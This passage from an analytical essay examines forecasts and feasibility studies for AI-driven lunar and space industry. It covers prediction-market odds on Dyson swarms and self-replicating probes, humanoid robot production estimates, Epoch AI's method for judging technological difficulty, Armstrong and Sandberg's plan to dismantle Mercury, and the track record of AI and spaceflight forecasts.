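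Orbital space is also limited. Satellites that need constant sunlight must orbit along the line between day and night, a narrow part of low orbit. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that low orbit could hold between 100,000 and over a million satellites. A million AI1 satellites would provide 120 gigawatts, only about a third of the ground capacity that Nishball and colleagues think possible in 2030. Marcy warns that very large arrays in low orbit would be bright enough to see in daylight, and that debris from collisions could cause a runaway chain of further collisions. Larger satellites or higher orbits would allow more computing, and the Google team thinks terawatts could fit.

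SpaceX has a commercial reason to go first that the cost studies mostly leave out. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) notes that both SpaceX and Blue Origin are spending heavily on giant rockets to lower the cost per kilogram, but Forethought estimates that Starship's nearest competitors are three to five years behind. SpaceX could use that time to claim orbits and build up its supply chain, even at a loss.

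Governments also have strategic reasons to build on the Moon. A mass driver can move far more cargo than rockets can because it needs no ferry that burns fuel to fly back, and the American Foreign Policy Council's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026) treats its economic and military value as inseparable. The best sites are scarce, since only a few polar ridges have both long periods of sunlight and ice nearby. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim lunar territory, but Ellery notes that whoever puts a structure there still owns the structure. In practice, that could keep others off a small ridge.

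Faster growth on Earth might matter even more to a government worried about military power. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow all the others combined. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled its industry every year while everyone else took two years, it would match the rest of the world combined in four years. It would give up that advantage if it sent its robots to the Moon and they doubled only every two years there. To keep its options open in space, a country could build a small base on a good lunar ridge while most of its robots built factories at home.

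## What forecasters and analysts have predicted

An industry that kept doubling after it had filled the Earth would eventually start building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. By November 2025, 46 people had answered, and their combined forecast was a 0.3% chance.

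Other questions cover smaller steps. Jgalt (2020) asked Metaculus users *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?*, referring to a self-replicating spacecraft. In Manifold's *Will a self-replicating space probe capable of exploring and utilizing resources*, traders bet play money on whether anyone will create such a probe before 2040.

| Question | Forecast | People forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
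| Dyson swarm under construction five years after AGI | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| Another spacecraft farther from Earth than Voyager 1 five years after AGI | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
| Fusion supplying over 10% of the world's energy by five years after AGI | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
| World energy use five years after AGI | 422,000 TWh a year | 28 | November 2025 |
| Von Neumann probe launched before 2050 | 10% | 83 | November 2025 |
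| Self-replicating space probe created before 2040 (Manifold) | 8% | 9 | March 2025 |

Metaculus forecasters gave less than a 1% chance that a spacecraft would pass Voyager 1 within five years of AGI. Of the forecasts, this one most directly contradicts the boldest claims about AI. In a passage in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Cotra predicts that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Voyager 1 is about one light-day away, so a craft travelling at even 1% of the speed of light would pass it in under four months.

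Forecasters allowed for large changes in energy supply. They gave fusion, which supplies no commercial power yet, a one-in-five chance of reaching a tenth of world energy use. If energy use matched their median forecast, that tenth would be about 4.8 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations produce today.

### The energy forecast in doublings

The world uses about 180,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy a year. The median forecast of 422,000 TWh is 2.3 times as much, or 1.2 doublings. The table compares this forecast with what the world would use after five years if energy use grew from today's level at the rates that economists of automation have proposed.

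| Path | Doublings in five years | Energy use at the end (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| Metaculus, lower quartile | 0.4 | 243,000 |
| Metaculus, median | 1.2 | 422,000 |
| Binder's transition from today's economy | 1.5 | 510,000 |
| Doubling every three years | 1.7 | 570,000 |
| Metaculus, upper quartile | 2.4 | 967,000 |
| Doubling every year | 5 | 5.8 million |

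The median is much closer to Binder's model than to the historical trend. Binder's row covers the transition before annual doubling begins, when electricity doubles after four years and again after six. The table applies the same growth to all energy.

The two forecasts also count time from different events. Binder's starts when robots can do all the work, while the Metaculus forecast starts at AGI, which might come several years before there are enough robots. With that delay, Binder's model would predict less growth than the Metaculus forecasters do. Some of their 1.2 doublings may also happen before AGI arrives.

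Forecasters and analysts disagree more about the extreme outcomes. In February 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) had a median forecast of 425,000 TWh from 19 forecasters, who gave a 0.4% chance of consumption exceeding 100 million TWh. Reaching that level within five years would take nine doublings of current consumption, or one every six or seven months.

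The low odds on a Dyson swarm are therefore weak evidence against fast growth. Earth has room for between five and eleven doublings, so an economy that doubled every year after AGI arrived would only just be running short of land when the question closed. A forecaster could expect annual doubling and still give a Dyson swarm a 0.3% chance.

### Strict rules and small crowds

To count in Manifold's market, a probe must choose its own sites, mine them and make working copies of itself without direct help from Earth. Its makers must publish their methods, and two independent organisations must confirm the result. A lunar industry that grew a thousandfold while importing its chips and relying on human operators wouldn't count. However, a demonstration in a laboratory on Earth, using simulated lunar or asteroid material, would be enough.

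The 8% is also a poor measure of traders' beliefs. Someone certain that nobody would build the probe could spend 92 units of play money and collect 100 in 2040, a return of under 0.6% a year. Hardly anyone would tie up money for that long to correct the price, so it can stay too high for years.

Metaculus avoids this problem because its users don't stake money, but they still have to wait a decade or more to find out whether they were right. Few people answer such questions. Between February and November 2025, the upper quartile of the energy forecast fell from 1.65 million TWh to 967,000 TWh, while the number of forecasters rose by only nine.

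Questions about the world five years after AGI are also harder than ordinary ones, because forecasters first have to imagine AGI, and they may imagine quite different things. One might picture a chatbot that can do office work, and another a million robot factories. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional questions like these first among the remaining challenges.

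### Moon landings and lunar business

Most forecasts about the Moon concern people. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected a permanent settlement to have lasted a year by August 2040, more than four years after Musk's ten-year timeline ends. The probability on Metaculus' *Will there be a sustained human settlement on the Moon* (2022), which covers a year-long settlement before 2030, was 0.5% in February 2025. It had fallen to 0.1% by November, according to the page of a related question by Pshyeah (2018).

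In December 2024, the median forecast from 267 people on Metaculus' *When will the next human being walk on the Moon?* was April 2029. They gave a one-in-four chance of a landing before late November 2026, but that date has passed without one. Ruling out those early dates and keeping the rest of the forecast unchanged would move the median to around the end of 2030. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, still expects astronauts on the Moon in 2028.

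A robot factory doesn't need astronauts, so in principle it could be built before a settlement. But SpaceX would use Starship for both, and if Starship isn't ready to land people, it is unlikely to be landing thousands of tonnes of machinery.

Manifold's market *Will NASA start building a moon base before 2036?* stood at 40% in December 2025, with six traders. That is probably out of date, because NASA has since committed $20 billion to a base and chosen companies to compete for deliveries.

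The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that the lunar economy will total $343 billion to $566 billion through 2050, according to Gerut (2026) in *Deloitte puts the lunar economy at up to $566 billion by 2050*. The higher figure averages about $24 billion a year, roughly NASA's current budget. Half of the higher figure is for basics such as transport, power and communications. Manufacturing in space accounts for $106 billion, or a little over $4 billion a year.

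To reach the high figure, companies would have to make rocket fuel from lunar ice, extract helium-3 (a rare gas useful for cooling quantum computers) and put AI data centres in orbit around the Moon. Deloitte sells a cybersecurity system for spacecraft, so it has some interest in a high forecast. Even so, its most optimistic case is an ordinary growing industry, which would probably have very different finances from one that grew from 100 tonnes to a million tonnes by 2050.

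### How many robots?

Forecasters are much more willing to make predictions about robots, and the numbers have risen quickly. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast that 1,000 humanoids would ship worldwide in 2025 and 182,000 a year by 2030. Counterpoint counted 16,000 for 2025.

Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 90,000 robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The first figure looks too high, because Counterpoint expects only a little over 50,000. To grow from 50,000 to 1.2 million in four years, production would have to double every ten or eleven months. That is slower than the growth in the first half of 2026, but production would still have to double more than six more times to reach the 100 million robots a year that Lee has in mind.

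The forecasts are somewhat inconsistent. The median of 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million robots sold for housework alone before 2031. If shipments grew steadily between Bank of America's two figures, companies would ship only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes over those years. On Manifold, 19 traders put the chance at 76% in RemNi's market *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*. If the Metaculus median were right, the world would pass a million well before 2033.

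In September 2025, forecasters gave China a 95% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoid robots by the end of that year, according to Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). They gave Tesla only an 8% chance of being able to do so by the end of 2027. Tesla would need to make just 1,000 robots of one model, but Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* counts only those that AI controls without direct human help. That condition matters because Tesla's robots are meant to build a lunar city.

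Forecasts can also change quickly in response to new evidence. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for this question had risen to 74%. The forecasts about Dyson swarms and von Neumann probes were made before that change, so they may now be too low.

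For a self-replicating industry, the ability to build matters more than price. In July 2026, 16 forecasters on Metaculus expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. If they are right, robots will be able to build small houses on Earth about three and a half years before Musk's deadline for a city on the Moon.

Metaculus's professional forecasters also disagree in *Laborers and Movers*. One calls humanoid robots experimental because of their cost, speed and energy use, while another thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent warehouse robots before 2030. A third points out that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however good they were.

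### Working out how hard a technology is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, thinks much of the disagreement about the long run arises because people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult particular technologies would be to build. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to make than an axe, and would still be harder with more intelligence.

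It proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Nobody has done this for a lunar factory, but the 2013 plan by Metzger and colleagues comes close on the first step because it lists every machine with its mass and output. For the second step, they took a timetable for robot intelligence from Moravec. They left out the third because their model doesn't include developing the technology.

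By a rough calculation, a million AI engineers, each as good as a human expert and working around the clock, could do 100,000 expert-years of design work, the low end of Shubov's estimate, in about eight days if they could divide it up perfectly. They couldn't shorten a three-year test of a furnace lining in the same way, so testing would take up almost all of the schedule.

Epoch AI names only one person, Binder, who has publicly done this kind of analysis with AI in mind. He studied how fast an energy system could double. Others have used GDP growth, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can build a particular machine, or the growth rates of fruit flies, which Epoch AI considers weak evidence on their own.

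Epoch AI responds to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates by citing past predictions that came true. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, though his equation could not be used to predict the date. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and says it aims to show a plausible route rather than to name a date.

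Another objection is that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than a human. Epoch AI replies that forecasters can instead consider a billion AIs as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build something within a few years, cleverer ones could too. If not, people would at least know that they disagree about what the extra cleverness could add.

### Taking Mercury apart

Epoch AI's most striking example of the method is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg study how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Their two main assumptions are that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including building things that reproduce, and that people can automate any task that can be performed at all.

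Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into more solar collectors, which beam their power back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, at about nine megajoules per kilogram;
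- turning material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of the planet is suitable for making them.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors could launch roughly 33 kilograms of material a second, or over 5 million tonnes in five years. At Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre, half of that material would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. The collector area would grow about 670-fold in each five-year round, and six rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. They calculate that the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

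They conclude that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works. That is true of the planet's mass and the size of the first panel, but the loop models only energy. It includes the mines, smelters, launchers and collector factories only as a five-year delay and leaves out the work of building them. The array makes 670 times its own mass in five years. Over the same period, an economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold, and the 1980 lunar seed would make only two and a half times its own mass without copying itself. If machinery rather than sunlight were the limit, dismantling Mercury would take much longer.

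The "six hours" in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" is the time the finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to send fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they could reach. This figure depends on a tiny payload, a replicator weighing 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that mass on the grounds that an acorn can weigh one gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also did the calculation for a 500-ton replicator, based on a design Freitas published in 1980.

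| Type of probe | Energy collection time, 30-gram replicator | Energy collection time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket, half the speed of light | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket, 80% of the speed of light | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket, 99% of the speed of light | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Epoch AI's summary of the study, that humanity could launch the project within decades starting from the 1980s design, is a little generous. The 31 years begin only once fully automated mining and manufacturing exist, and Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicators to become available at some point in "the next few millennia". They also write that checking a design against physics is much easier than estimating when anyone could build it. Their paper is good evidence that physics allows very fast growth in space, but it contains almost no evidence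 about the first 100 tonnes.

### How well forecasters have done on AI

Cautious forecasts about AI have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

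| Subject | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most of a forecasting panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
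| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none that were large | None that were large |

The last row matters most for lunar factories. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do on a computer, but they were right that the economy would carry on much as before. A factory on the Moon depends on changes in both AI capabilities and the wider economy, and there is quite strong evidence so far that the two can change at very different speeds.

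Prominent predictions with deadlines have done worse than those of Todd's company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and two predictions that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code and AI agents would join the workforce. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions. Still, most of the failed predictions were about how people work, while the successful one was about a test score.

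### How well forecasters have done on the Moon

In spaceflight, by contrast, nearly all the errors have been predictions of dates that were too early. *When Will Construction Begin on the Moon's First Permanent Shelter?* (2025) reports that NASA's first crewed landing since Apollo slipped from 2024 to 2026 and then to 2027 or later. The target is now 2028. NASA also expected to have a space station orbiting the Moon by the mid-2020s, but there isn't one. SpaceX has also missed its own dates, though its near-term flights have mostly slipped by weeks.

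Predictions of lunar industry have been less accurate than predictions of landings. O'Neill hoped for pilot plants by 2000. Chirikjian's timeframe for developing a lunar factory runs from 2014 to 2044, a range so wide that it is hard to fault but not very useful.

Metzger and colleagues made the most detailed prediction, and it covers AI as well as machinery. They used Moravec's scale, which ranks robots by the animal whose abilities they match.

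| Level | Expected by | What the robot can do | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2020 | Recognise objects and use that to guide its movements | Common in warehouses |
| Mouse | 2030 | Get better at a task through simple rewards and failures | Works for some tasks, unreliable on unfamiliar ones |
| Monkey | 2040 | Keep a mental model of the world and predict what others will do | Strong in software, weak in robots |
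| Human | 2050 | Reason abstractly and deal with the unexpected | AI reasons well enough to solve open problems in mathematics, but its robots still fail most of XDOF's tasks |

Robots reached lizard level on Moravec's scale roughly on time, and they look likely to reach mouse level by 2030 or sooner. Moravec expected robots to progress from reflexes to reasoning, but AI learned to reason abstractly decades ahead of schedule, before robots could reliably handle a screw. This helps the 2013 plan, which needs only mouse-level robots by the end, and whose robots would have help from much cleverer AI than Metzger and colleagues expected.

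The rest of the plan has made less progress. Metzger and colleagues wrote in 2013 that after another couple of decades of improvement, or by about 2033, robots would build the machines that print computer chips on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". Human workers still build those machines, and nobody has landed any of the plan's 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon.
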